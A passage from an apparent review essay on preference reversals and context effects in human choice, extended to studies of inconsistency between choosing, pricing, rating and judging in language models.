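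But the differences had no overall direction. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of the groupings by one method and 48% by the other. Economists have generally taken the evidence to show that people are more cautious when choosing. The direction did vary with the kind of problem. When people compared a sure sum with a gamble, they tended to be more cautious in choices if the gamble had two possible outcomes, and more cautious in valuations if it had three. Comparisons between two gambles showed no consistent pattern.

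These results reject the combination of stable preferences and the added assumptions, and at least one of those assumptions looks doubtful. A normal distribution has the same median and average, but the median valuation was $2.77 above the average. The lack of direction also doesn't settle the dispute about the classic reversals, because each comparison here came with a single valuation task, whereas in the classic design people price a P-bet and a long shot separately. But if the assumptions are roughly right, neither symmetric noise nor a general tendency to choose cautiously can explain what people did.

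The estimates also suggest that choices are about twice as variable as valuations. This somewhat supports the idea that the casino players' choices were close to coin flips while their prices were fairly accurate. If that idea is right, people should often change their choices when they face the same pair of bets again, which is easy to test.

### Asking the same people again

Loomes and Pogrebna give people the same choices several times and treat a preference as the probability of choosing one option over another. A person might choose a bet instead of £5 nearly always, instead of £7 about half the time, and instead of £10 almost never. Her point of stochastic indifference is the sum at which she is equally likely to choose either option, here about £7. It corresponds to the exact cash value that the bet would have for someone whose choices never varied.

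Their framework shows how single choices can mislead. Suppose that 100 people find a P-bet and a $-bet equally good, and both bets as good as £6. They choose the $-bet over £8 in cash 27% of the time but the P-bet over £8 only 7% of the time, because they are less sure what the $-bet is worth. If each person chooses once between each pair of options, about 12 or 13 people will appear to have circular preferences of the kind that would explain classic reversals, and only two or three will appear to have the opposite kind. This difference would be significant on a standard statistical test, although everyone's underlying preferences are transitive. This is another reason for caution about experiments that diagnose reversals from one choice per pair and one preset sum of cash.

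In Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment, 101 people chose between a 30% chance of £40 and a 70% chance of £15. They also chose four times between each bet and each sure amount from £4 to £12, in £1 steps, with other questions in between. Loomes and Pogrebna calculated each person's indifference point for a bet from how often that person took it. Someone who took the bet 16 times out of 36, for example, had an indifference point of £7.50. Only 10 people had indifference points that ranked the bets differently from most of their direct choices. Nine of these differences were in the classic direction, which is unlikely to be chance, but the largest discrepancy was £1.50.

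The second experiment added prices. A new group of 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also valued each bet four times under the random-offer mechanism, by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions avoided the words "price", "buy" and "sell".

| How Loomes and Pogrebna valued the bets | Classic reversals | Opposite reversals |
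|---|---|---|
| From repeated choices between each bet and cash | 12 | 1 |
| From the median of four direct valuations | 117 | 1 |

Taking the median of several answers should remove much of the random error, so reversals should have become rare if noise caused them. Most people also chose consistently, with 127 of the 184 taking the P-bet all eight times and another 17 taking the $-bet all eight times. Of the 117 who reversed in the classic direction, 85 chose the P-bet every time but typically valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay.

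We can also apply the attainable-set test to these figures. The P-bet won 80% of the choices, but only 14% of people gave it the higher median valuation. That gap is 66 points, and the most that symmetric errors allow is 50. Symmetry is the weakest assumption in O'Donoghue and colleagues' table that still limits the shape of the errors. So even under this assumption, noise does not explain these reversals, although it could explain many others in the literature.

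People who valued one $-bet much higher than its P-bet usually did the same with a second pair (a rank correlation of 0.89). But the size of that difference was unrelated to the difference inferred from their choices (a correlation of 0.005). Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing involve different mental processes, and decline to say which reveals people's true preferences.

### When some comparisons are harder than others

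Noise could still explain reversals if it biases people's answers as well as scattering them. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that people have stable preferences but find some options hard to compare, and that this difficulty biases the prices they give.

One of their examples uses phone plans. Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan B costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. Almost anyone can see that A is the better deal. Plan C, at $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte, is harder to compare with B, because C is much worse on one feature and much better on the other. Shubatt and Yang capture this by dividing the difference in value between two options by a measure of how dissimilar they are:

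P(x over y) = G((value of x − value of y) / dissimilarity of x and y)

G is a function that rises with the ratio and equals one half when the ratio is zero. For phone plans, the dissimilarity is the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. A customer who uses 10 gigabytes a month would save $9.95 by choosing A over B. These plans differ by 5 cents on the monthly fee and $10 on data, so the ratio is 9.95/10.05, or 0.99. She would save $7.45 by choosing C over B, but those plans differ by $21.05 on the fee and $28.50 on data, so the ratio is only 7.45/49.55, or 0.15. The logistic formula depends only on the savings, so it gives fairly similar results for the two comparisons.

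Experiments support this part of the account. In one, people chose phone plans for an imaginary customer and could earn real bonuses for saving money. They contradicted their own earlier answer around 5% of the time when one plan was better on nearly everything, and more than four times as often when the tradeoffs were steepest. In a large set of choices between gambles, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30% as the tradeoffs got steeper. Differences in how much was at stake between the options do not explain these results.

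The bias appears when people value an option against a price list, a table whose rows each offer a choice between the option and a different sum of money. Someone with no idea where the option belongs in the list has no reason to prefer one position to another, so on average she will put it near the middle. If she has some idea, her answer will lie between the right place and the middle. Shubatt and Yang call this a pull to the centre.

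One bet offers a 19% chance of $23.50 and another offers a 94% chance of $4.75, so each is worth about $4.47 on average. Suppose a slightly risk-averse woman values the long shot at $4.00 and the safer bet at $4.40, so she usually chooses the safer bet. The long shot is very unlike a sure sum, and its possible prices run from $0 to $23.50. If her price moves a third of the way from $4.00 to the midpoint of that range, $11.75, she prices the long shot at $6.58. The safer bet is easy to compare with cash, so her price might move only a tenth of the way from $4.40 to the midpoint of its range, about $2.38, which gives $4.20. (The personal values and the fractions are invented.) She shows the classic reversal, usually choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher, although her underlying ranking of the two bets never changes.

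If reversals occur because noise pulls answers about hard-to-value bets toward the middle of the possible range, changing the units of the answer should remove them. Shubatt and Yang asked people what chance of winning a fixed large prize would be as good as each bet. With a prize of $24, the long shot is easy to value, because a 19% chance of $23.50 is very similar to a 19% chance of $24. The safer bet becomes the harder one to value, and its possible answers run from 0% to 94%, so the pull toward the middle raises its valuation. The overall reversal they found when people answered in dollars disappeared when people answered in probabilities.

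The same thing happened with delayed payments. One of their examples compares $27 in 750 days with $8.25 in 30 days. People may overvalue the later payment because it is hard to compare with immediate cash and the middle of its range is $13.50. When people instead stated the delay that would make a fixed payment equally attractive, the overall reversal disappeared again. Shubatt and Yang had predicted this, and nobody had reported it before.

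Purely random error would not produce these results, because it would raise the typical price as often as it lowered it. Shubatt and Yang also found reversals in median valuations, which is evidence against noise-based theories in which a person's median price agrees with her choices.

But scale compatibility makes the same predictions about units. Answering in probabilities should favour the P-bet, and answering in days should favour the earlier payment. So the disappearance of the reversals shows that they depend on how people answer, but not whether the cause is difficulty or attention.

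Loomes and Pogrebna's figures fit a pull to the centre for their $-bet, but not for their P-bet or an 80% chance of £40. For the $-bet, people's choices implied an average value of £6.55, while their direct valuations averaged £18.32, much closer to £25, the middle of the possible range. For the P-bet, choices implied £8.18 and people valued it at £8.87, further from the middle of £6. For the 80% chance of £40, one group's choices implied £25.12 and another group's valuations gave £29.02, again further from the middle, which was £20. The participants used a slider rather than a list, so the theory may not apply directly, but starting from the prize and adjusting too little would explain why valuations were higher than choices implied for all three bets.

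### Paying for a gamble and demanding payment to take it

Vosgerau and Peer argue in *Extreme malleability of preferences* that even a genuine reversal is weak evidence for constructed preferences. A person who prices the $-bet too high may still have a firm liking for both bets and know roughly how much she likes each. They propose a stricter criterion that requires the same person to value the same thing positively on one occasion and negatively on another.

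In two experiments with real incentives, Vosgerau and Peer found that participants would pay to take part in a gamble and then demand compensation to take part in another with identical outcomes and probabilities. Paying to play implies that the gamble is better than nothing to the participant, while demanding payment implies that it is worse, so a single stable preference cannot account for both. This comparison doesn't depend on how she ranks the gamble against some other bet. Vosgerau and Peer conclude that people can be risk-averse and risk-seeking about the same prospect.

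Noise can still change the sign of a person's valuation if the gamble is worth close to nothing. Someone who values it at 10 cents, with typical errors of a dollar, will often give a negative value. The pull to the centre could also change the sign. If one question offered only prices to pay and another only amounts of compensation, an unsure person would tend to choose amounts near the middle of each list, and so seem to like the gamble in the first case and dislike it in the second. The criterion is most convincing when the amounts are well away from zero, the person repeats them, and both questions allow positive and negative values.

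### What many repetitions would show

O'Donoghue and colleagues' tests need most of their assumptions because experimenters combine answers from different people. With enough answers from one respondent, experimenters need to assume only that the errors are symmetric. If she chooses the P-bet in 180 of 200 choice trials, she should also price it higher than the other bet in more than half of 200 separate pricing trials, apart from sampling error. People get tired and remember their earlier answers, but a language model can answer the same question hundreds of times without seeing its earlier answers.

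The accounts then make different predictions about a respondent who consistently chooses the P-bet:

| Account | Median prices over many trials | Valuing the bets in probabilities | Adding more rows at the low end of a price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences with symmetric noise | P-bet higher | P-bet higher | No systematic change |
| Stable preferences with a pull to the centre | $-bet can be higher | P-bet higher | Lowers the price of the $-bet |
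| Weights that depend on the units of the answer | $-bet can be higher | P-bet higher | No change from the weights alone |

Repetition can therefore rule out symmetric noise, but it can't distinguish between the other two accounts, because under both, choices and prices could still disagree after any number of trials. Changing the spacing of a price list might distinguish them. An unsure respondent should choose a price near the middle row, so adding rows at the low end should lower her price. Loomes and Pogrebna cite several studies in which the range and spacing of the rows affected people's answers. If these effects were strongest for options that are hardest to compare with money, that would favour Shubatt and Yang's account, in which the respondent has a stable ranking and her choices between two options reflect that ranking better than her prices do.

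## Choosing, pricing and rating in language models

A researcher can ask a language model to choose between two bets in one session and to price each bet in separate sessions. The sessions share no memory, so the model can't adjust its prices to fit its choice. In 2026 one author posted an experiment of this kind on an internet forum. It applied Lichtenstein and Slovic's design to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, and all four showed preference reversals.

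### The classic bets, put to four models

The author used 28 pairs of a P-bet and a $-bet. In some pairs the average winnings were nearly equal, and in others one bet was modestly better. In eight more pairs, used as checks, one bet was plainly better. For every pair, each model answered three questions in separate sessions, one asking which bet it preferred and one asking for the selling price of each bet. Each question had three wordings. One gave the probabilities as decimals, another gave them as fractions, and the third described the bets as things the model owned. Each model answered every wording ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. That makes 6,480 answers per model and 25,920 in all.

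Since no session produced both a choice and a price, the author calculated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with a randomly drawn pair of prices. If c is the share of choices that go to the P-bet, and v is the share of price comparisons that it wins (with ties split evenly), then:

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers classic reversals and the second covers the opposite kind. A model that chooses the P-bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time has an inconsistency of 0.52 + 0.07, or 59%. With the decimal wording, the four models averaged:

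| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least inconsistency that c and v allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Every model was more consistent at its highest setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Inconsistency was low on the check pairs, so the models could compare bets well enough when they didn't have to weigh a better chance of winning against a bigger prize.

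The models' reversals run in the same direction as people's and occur at similar rates. As shares of all pairs, the casino players' results are about 38% classic reversals and 5% opposite ones, which is close to the models' results at the lowest setting and above them at the highest. The comparison is rough because each casino player gave both the choice and the prices, while the models' figures pair answers from unrelated sessions.

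Pairing unrelated answers creates some disagreement by itself, so the last row of the table gives the lowest rate of disagreement possible under any pairing. For example, if a model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, its choices and prices must disagree in at least 45% of cases. The gap between the last two rows shrank from 14 points to under 4 as reasoning increased, so more of the improvement came from steadier answers than from choices and prices moving closer together.

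Noise could still explain the averages if prices are noisier than choices. Suppose a model prefers the P-bet in every pair, but chooses it 82% of the time and prices it higher 52.5% of the time. It would show 39% classic reversals and 9.5% opposite ones, almost exactly the results at the lowest setting, although its preferences never change. Under the symmetric errors that O'Donoghue and colleagues assume, a respondent who answers many times shouldn't favor the bet it likes less in more than half of its answers, except by chance. One could therefore test for symmetric noise by counting the pairs in which a model chose the P-bet more than half the time but priced it higher less than half the time. If there are many more of these than chance would produce, symmetric noise is not the explanation.

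The author fixed the plan in advance, balanced the order in which the bets appeared, and discarded only nine unreadable answers. But this is one person's forum report, based on an unfinished paper, and the author asked readers to criticise the method. The author also couldn't tell whether the models weigh prizes more heavily when pricing, as people seem to, or learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal. Testing the models on bets that don't resemble the famous ones would help separate these explanations.

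### Prices that do not add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested prices without gambles. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and asked for prices in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, they named two items with their list prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two offers.

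In an invented example, a model's answers put the most a traveller would pay at $300 for a morning flight and $380 for an evening one. The list prices are $250 and $310, so she would gain $50 from the morning flight and $70 from the evening one, and the evening fare could rise by $20 before she stopped preferring it. If the model gives $60 for that increase, no single set of values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues also checked whether direct comparisons between two offers matched the sum of comparisons through a third.

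Averaging repeated answers to each question still left large inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question. Random errors that average zero can't explain this, because both kinds of answer are in dollars and their averages should match. A bias in one kind of answer could, such as a tendency to name a moderate price when an item is hard for the model to value.

These results resemble the human ones only in being inconsistent. The test has no equivalent of the long-shot bet that people overprice. The models were also estimating what somebody else would pay, so the inconsistency may come from errors in those estimates and not from any preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much she has already spent, which is reasonable for small differences in price but less so for a traveller near the limit of her budget.

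Answers are much more consistent when researchers keep to one method. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices between pairs of outcomes. Across seven models, these rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the other choices. People's choices were similarly consistent in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments.

### Rating things alone and side by side

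People's preference between two objects can also depend on whether they see them together (joint evaluation) or separately (separate evaluation). The psychologist Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in the 1990s with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Hsee argued that hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare it with, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

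Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, compared the same two procedures in models. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers show how a model turns amounts of money into words and numbers about feelings, and don't imply that it has any. Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve to the ratings, separately for gains and losses:

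rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ describes how fast ratings grow with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. When the nine models with post-training rated each amount in a separate session, their exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. At an exponent of 0.2, making a win ten times as large raises its rating by only 58%, and at 0.01 by about 2%. A standard estimate for people, based on choices rather than ratings, is 0.88.

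Two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano, also rated the amounts in two other ways. In one, they rated the amounts one at a time but could see their earlier answers. In the other, they rated all the amounts in a single list. The ratings for £10 below come from the fitted curves.

| Model and procedure | Exponent for gains | Rating for winning £1 | Rating for winning £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, each amount alone | 0.20 | 18 | 29 |
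| Kimi K2.5, earlier answers visible | 0.56 | 11 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5, all amounts together | 0.96 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5-nano, each amount alone | 0.16 | 27 | 39 |
| GPT-5-nano, earlier answers visible | 0.34 | 21 | 46 |
| GPT-5-nano, all amounts together | 0.98 | 2 | 15 |

£10 always gets a higher rating than £1, so the ranking doesn't reverse as it did with Hsee's dictionaries, but the tradeoffs depend on whether the amounts are rated alone or together. An agent that made decisions by adding up Kimi's ratings would prefer two wins of £1 to one win of £10 if the amounts were rated alone (37 against 29), but would strongly prefer the single £10 win if they were rated together (42 against 9).

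The models' curves bend in the same direction as people's, and comparison makes an attribute easier for both to use, but the models' separate ratings are far more curved than the human estimate. Unlike people, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains about four times as strongly as small losses. People doing the same task rate gains and losses roughly equally, and when they choose between gambles they usually give losses about twice the weight of gains.

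Random scatter doesn't explain such a large and regular change in the curves, which Marks and Vollberg fitted to 30 runs of each model under each procedure. Shubatt and Yang's pull to the centre might explain part of it. A model shown one amount at a time has nothing to indicate whether £3 is large or small for this task, so it may give every win a moderately happy rating. Kimi's separate ratings of 18 and 29 lie on either side of 25, the middle of the positive half of the scale. Gemini's ratings don't fit this explanation, since it rated large wins at the very top of the scale and even small ones at about 38.

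One possible explanation is that the models have stored values and only their use of the scale has changed. Similarly, a teacher who gives an essay 14 out of 20 before seeing the others, and 11 afterwards, may not have changed her mind about the essay. Marks and Vollberg instead suggest that models construct these valuations when asked for them. Ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, because a rating of 29 doesn't correspond to a fixed value.

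There are also simpler reasons for caution. When a model rates everything together, it answers with a numbered list, and this format might lead it to spread its numbers out. The procedure with visible earlier answers keeps the original format, and it straightened the curves only partly. Marks and Vollberg's quality checks also flagged some of GPT-5-nano's ratings in the list condition, but their conclusions held when they removed all flagged answers. They tried the comparative procedures on only two models, though they found the same straightening when they described the gains and losses as movements in share prices.

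### Ratings that do not predict choices

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between sure amounts and gambles with even odds. Five models, including Kimi, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payout was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Kimi would choose differently if it followed its separate ratings. With an exponent of 0.2, it rates £12 only about 25% higher than £4, so it would take a sure £4 over an even chance of £12 or nothing, even though the gamble pays £6 on average.

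The preference for gains over losses also largely disappeared from the models' choices. The choices gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of equal gains, so they showed little of the human aversion to losses either.

Marks and Vollberg tested the connection directly by predicting each run's choices from its ratings and comparing the results with predictions based on the money alone. The predictions from ratings were not reliably more accurate. They were more accurate in one case, when Kimi could see its earlier ratings as it chose, but this advantage disappeared once Marks and Vollberg also let the money-based predictions vary from run to run.

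This doesn't establish that the models keep one set of values for rating and another for choosing, because a choice always involves a comparison, and ratings made by comparison were close to proportional to the money, as the choices were. The largest disagreement was between choices and ratings made in isolation. Hsee's account roughly predicts this, but people become more averse to losses when they compare, while the models weighed gains and losses more equally.

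### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The judge can score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers and pick the better one. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often the two methods disagree. They counted a pair of answers as inconsistent if the higher-scoring answer did not win the comparison, or if two answers with equal scores did not tie.

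They tested judges on about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions ranging from creative writing to difficult requests from real users. The first column of figures gives the share of pairs that were inconsistent with ordinary scores out of 5, and the second gives the share with their remedy.

| Judge | Scores from 1 to 5 | With TrustJudge's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
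| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

Wang and colleagues designed their remedy, TrustJudge, around their diagnosis that a scale of five whole numbers loses information. Suppose a judge gives one essay a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and gives a second essay a 90% probability of scoring 4 and a 10% probability of scoring 3. Both essays will probably score 4, but the judge may well pick the first when it compares them, which Wang and colleagues would count as inconsistent. TrustJudge averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 4.4 and 3.9. It also has the judge score out of 100, then converts the result to the original scale. Each change reduced inconsistency by itself, and the two together reduced it further for all four judges in the table.

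A judge with a fixed ranking would still produce a good part of the original disagreement by rounding its scores. The rest could be noise, because a judge that finds two answers almost equal may score one slightly higher and then pick the other. The measure also counts disagreements in any direction, whereas the classic reversals run in a particular direction, so the judges resemble people here only in being inconsistent.

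These judges are now old models. Wang and colleagues made only one comparison involving reasoning, in which a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training was inconsistent on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Higher reasoning settings made models more consistent in the gamble experiment, but that experiment compared the same model at two settings rather than two models with different training.

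Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue more generally for noise as the explanation. If judges follow the logistic formula, their verdicts should change often when two texts are similar in quality and rarely when they are far apart. Brocai and Becker had six models compare school reading passages and student essays that people had already ranked or graded, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times for 66% of the most closely matched pairs of reading passages and 96% of the most widely separated pairs. All six models were more consistent on the widely separated pairs, for both passages and essays.

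The size of the gap therefore matters, as a random-utility model predicts, but the errors are not always random. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on a pair of reading passages, it favoured whichever came first 97% of the time. With student essays, it did so only 3% of the time. Random errors would favour each position about equally often. The model seems to have a fairly stable ranking and to decide close cases by position, and which position it favours depends on the material.

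This kind of context-dependence can be severe without destroying the ranking. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the pairs of reading passages. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Averaging over both orders cancels a preference for one position, but it would not cancel a reversal between choosing and pricing, because those two methods favour different kinds of bet.

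### Principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then about concrete cases. For example, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then presented cases in which a self-driving car was about to hit five pedestrians and could swerve into one other person, or into two. They wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, and put each one to the models in ten wordings. They then compared how often a model favoured a principle in general with how often its choices in the cases fitted it. The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

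Small samples inflate these averages because Gu and colleagues count a difference in either direction as positive, so chance differences don't cancel out. If a model's answers were coin tosses, two sets of ten would differ by about 18 points on average. Such noise could account for a fair part of the 37 points, but not for the largest gaps. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's two shares differed by the full 100 points.

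Some of the paired questions also differ in content. One asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and the case that follows has the model play Peter, who must choose between two women. A model could answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income. Similarly, a single utility function can allow for sacrificing one person to save five but not to save two. These gaps resemble the difference between what people say they value and what they do, but many of the pairs don't test procedure invariance, because the two questions aren't equivalent.

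In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then ranked the values again from the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. They found that the size of the gap between the two rankings depended heavily on whether the models faced a forced choice between two options or could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They left those two answers out of the ranking.

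The two rankings agreed much better when models could decline to choose between values in the abstract but still had to decide the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When forced to answer the abstract questions, the models had apparently settled many near-ties arbitrarily. But when they could also decline the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below because few decisions remained for ranking the values.

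The models always gave their most likely answer, so random variation between runs is not the cause. But forcing them to choose between near-equal options has a similar effect and probably produced much of the original gap. An agent with a fixed utility function can also reasonably answer "depends", because such a function ranks outcomes and need not put truthfulness above privacy in every situation. A mismatch between abstract values and decisions is therefore weaker evidence of constructed preferences than a reversal between choosing and pricing the same bet.

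Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its own ranking of the values by putting that ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably help, and it made the Claude models' choices less consistent with their rankings.

### Short answers and long ones

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, varied only how much a model had to write. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should tell others about her health. In the short version, the model picked an action. Nair and Wang counted a choice to disclose in favour of values such as honesty and courage, and against privacy. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most, and Nair and Wang gave more weight to values that appeared earlier.

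In five families of small models, the two versions gave only weakly correlated rankings of the values. Rankings from long answers of different lengths also generally agreed weakly, although the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to the ranking from 5. Post-training improved the agreement modestly. People's preferences can also depend on the order in which they think of reasons, as query theory holds, but there is no established direction or size of effect in people to compare with Nair and Wang's results.

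Noise limits how closely two such rankings can agree. If each method's ranking correlates only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, the two methods can't be expected to correlate above 0.5 even when they measure the same thing. Nair and Wang had the models write ten long answers to the same dilemmas and compared the resulting rankings. OLMo 7B's rankings agreed poorly with one another, so its weak correlation between short and long answers may be mostly noise. The other models were more consistent across long answers, which leaves more room for a real effect of length. Even then, the short answers measure which action a model picks, while the long ones measure which arguments it puts first. A person might mention honesty first out of politeness and still decide to keep Emma's secret.

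## How other options on the menu change a choice

A context effect involves only one task, unlike a reversal between choosing and pricing, which involves two. People choose from a menu each time, and the experimenter changes the other options on it.

Suppose a magazine rates laptops out of 10 for speed and for battery life. Laptop A scores 8 for speed and 4 for battery life, or (8, 4), and laptop B scores (4, 8). Shoppers split evenly between them. When the shop adds a third laptop, the split can change in several ways:

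| Added laptop | Name of the effect | What happens | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), as fast as A but with a worse battery | Attraction | A's share rises | Regularity |
| (2, 10), slower than B but with a better battery | Compromise | B, now the middle option, gains on A | Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and regularity if B's own share rises |
| (7.9, 4.1), almost the same as A | Similarity | The new laptop takes buyers mainly from A | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |

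The laptop rated (8, 2) is a decoy. Nobody has a reason to choose it over A, which is just as fast and has a better battery, but B is slower than the decoy, so B isn't better on both attributes. If adding the decoy raises A's share from 50% to 58%, this violates regularity, the property of standard random-utility models that a new option can't make an existing one more popular.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter condition. It requires the ratio of any two options' shares to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The logistic formula meets this condition because, on a larger menu, it gives each option a share proportional to the exponential of its utility. Adding an option therefore reduces every other option's share by the same fraction.

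The similarity effect violates this stricter condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, but gives little reason to doubt that people have stable tastes. If half the shoppers want speed, they will split between A and its near-copy, giving those two options 25% each and the other option 50%. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would require a third each. *Assortment Optimization under the Sequential Multinomial Logit Model* (2017) retells an old example in which two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony compete with a Debussy suite. A random-utility model can reproduce the pattern if the errors for similar options rise and fall together.

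### Beers, cameras and pens

The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked students to choose between products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy that was worse than one option but not the other raised the share of students who chose the first option by about nine percentage points on average.

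In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best defend. A shopper can defend laptop A because it beats the decoy outright, or a middle option because it avoids both extremes. In his experiments, products gained share when they became the middle option. This effect and the decoy effect tended to be stronger when participants expected to justify their choices to others.

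Simonson and Tversky gave a well-known example of the compromise effect in 1992. One group split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 22% chose the $170 camera, 57% the $240 camera and 21% the $470 camera. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the $240 model's share rose from 50% to 72%, which clearly breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. The evidence against regularity is much weaker, because the $240 camera's overall share rose by only 7 points, and with a little over 100 people in each group, that could easily be chance.

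They also offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When the menu included a second, less attractive pen, 46% took the elegant one and 2% took the other. On its own, this 10-point rise could also be chance, but it agrees with the earlier results on beers and cars.

### Judging a difference by the range on the menu

One explanation is that people judge a difference by how large it is compared with the range on the menu. Two points of battery life seem like a lot if the laptops differ by at most four points, and less if they differ by six. Range normalization turns this into a formula. For each attribute, subtract the lowest value on the menu and divide by the range, then add up the results:

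score = (speed − lowest speed) / (range of speeds) + (battery − lowest battery) / (range of batteries)

With only A and B on the menu, both ranges are 4 and the laptops tie. The decoy at (8, 2) widens the battery range from 4 to 6 and leaves the speed range unchanged:

| Menu | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | |
| A, B and the decoy | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

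A's advantage in speed still counts as a full point. Its four-point disadvantage in battery life now counts as only 4/6 of a point, so A moves ahead by 0.33.

This breaks regularity only if choices respond strongly enough to the scores. If each option's share is proportional to the exponential of three times its score, A's share rises from 50% to 58%. But the formula also gives B and the decoy 21% each, whereas people hardly ever choose a decoy once they see that another option beats it. Range normalization therefore needs an additional assumption, such as a first step in which people discard options that another option beats.

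The formula also misses some effects altogether. A laptop rated (7, 4) is clearly worse than A, but adding it changes neither range, so the formula predicts no attraction effect. Adding the extreme laptop at (2, 10) widens both ranges to 6 and gives all three laptops a score of 1, so the formula predicts no compromise effect either.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) contrasts relative thinking, in which a wider range makes a given difference count for less, with focusing, in which larger differences attract more attention. If focusing led shoppers to multiply each rating by the range of that attribute, then with the decoy present, speed would get a weight of 4 and battery life a weight of 6. A would score 56 and B would score 64, so the decoy would help B. The attraction effect fits relative thinking better, at least for decoys like this one.

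Guo and colleagues apply a related theory, in which shoppers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, to shortlists drawn up by an AI assistant. In their model, the assistant ranks products correctly and shows each customer the best two. Some customers who would buy a premium product over a basic one switch to a mid-range product when the assistant shows it in place of the basic one. They can end up worse off even though the premium product is still on the list and costs less than before. This is a mathematical result, not an experiment, but it means an assistant with no context effects of its own could still cause them in its user.

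People might also ignore the size of differences and use only ranks. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) analyse such a rule in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*. With three options, an option gets three points for coming first on an attribute, two for second and one for third. With a decoy at (7, 2), A gets 5 points, B gets 4 and the decoy gets 3, so A moves ahead of B. With the extreme laptop at (2, 10), all three get 4 points. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that this rule cannot produce the compromise effect, because coming second on both attributes never scores higher than coming first on one and last on the other.

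If shoppers pay full attention to both attributes, this rule makes each option's share proportional to its points, so A's share falls from 50% to 42% when the decoy is added. A overtakes B only because B's share falls more. A reported attraction effect may therefore mean either that the favoured option's share rose or that it rose only relative to its rival's, and only a rise in the share itself violates regularity.

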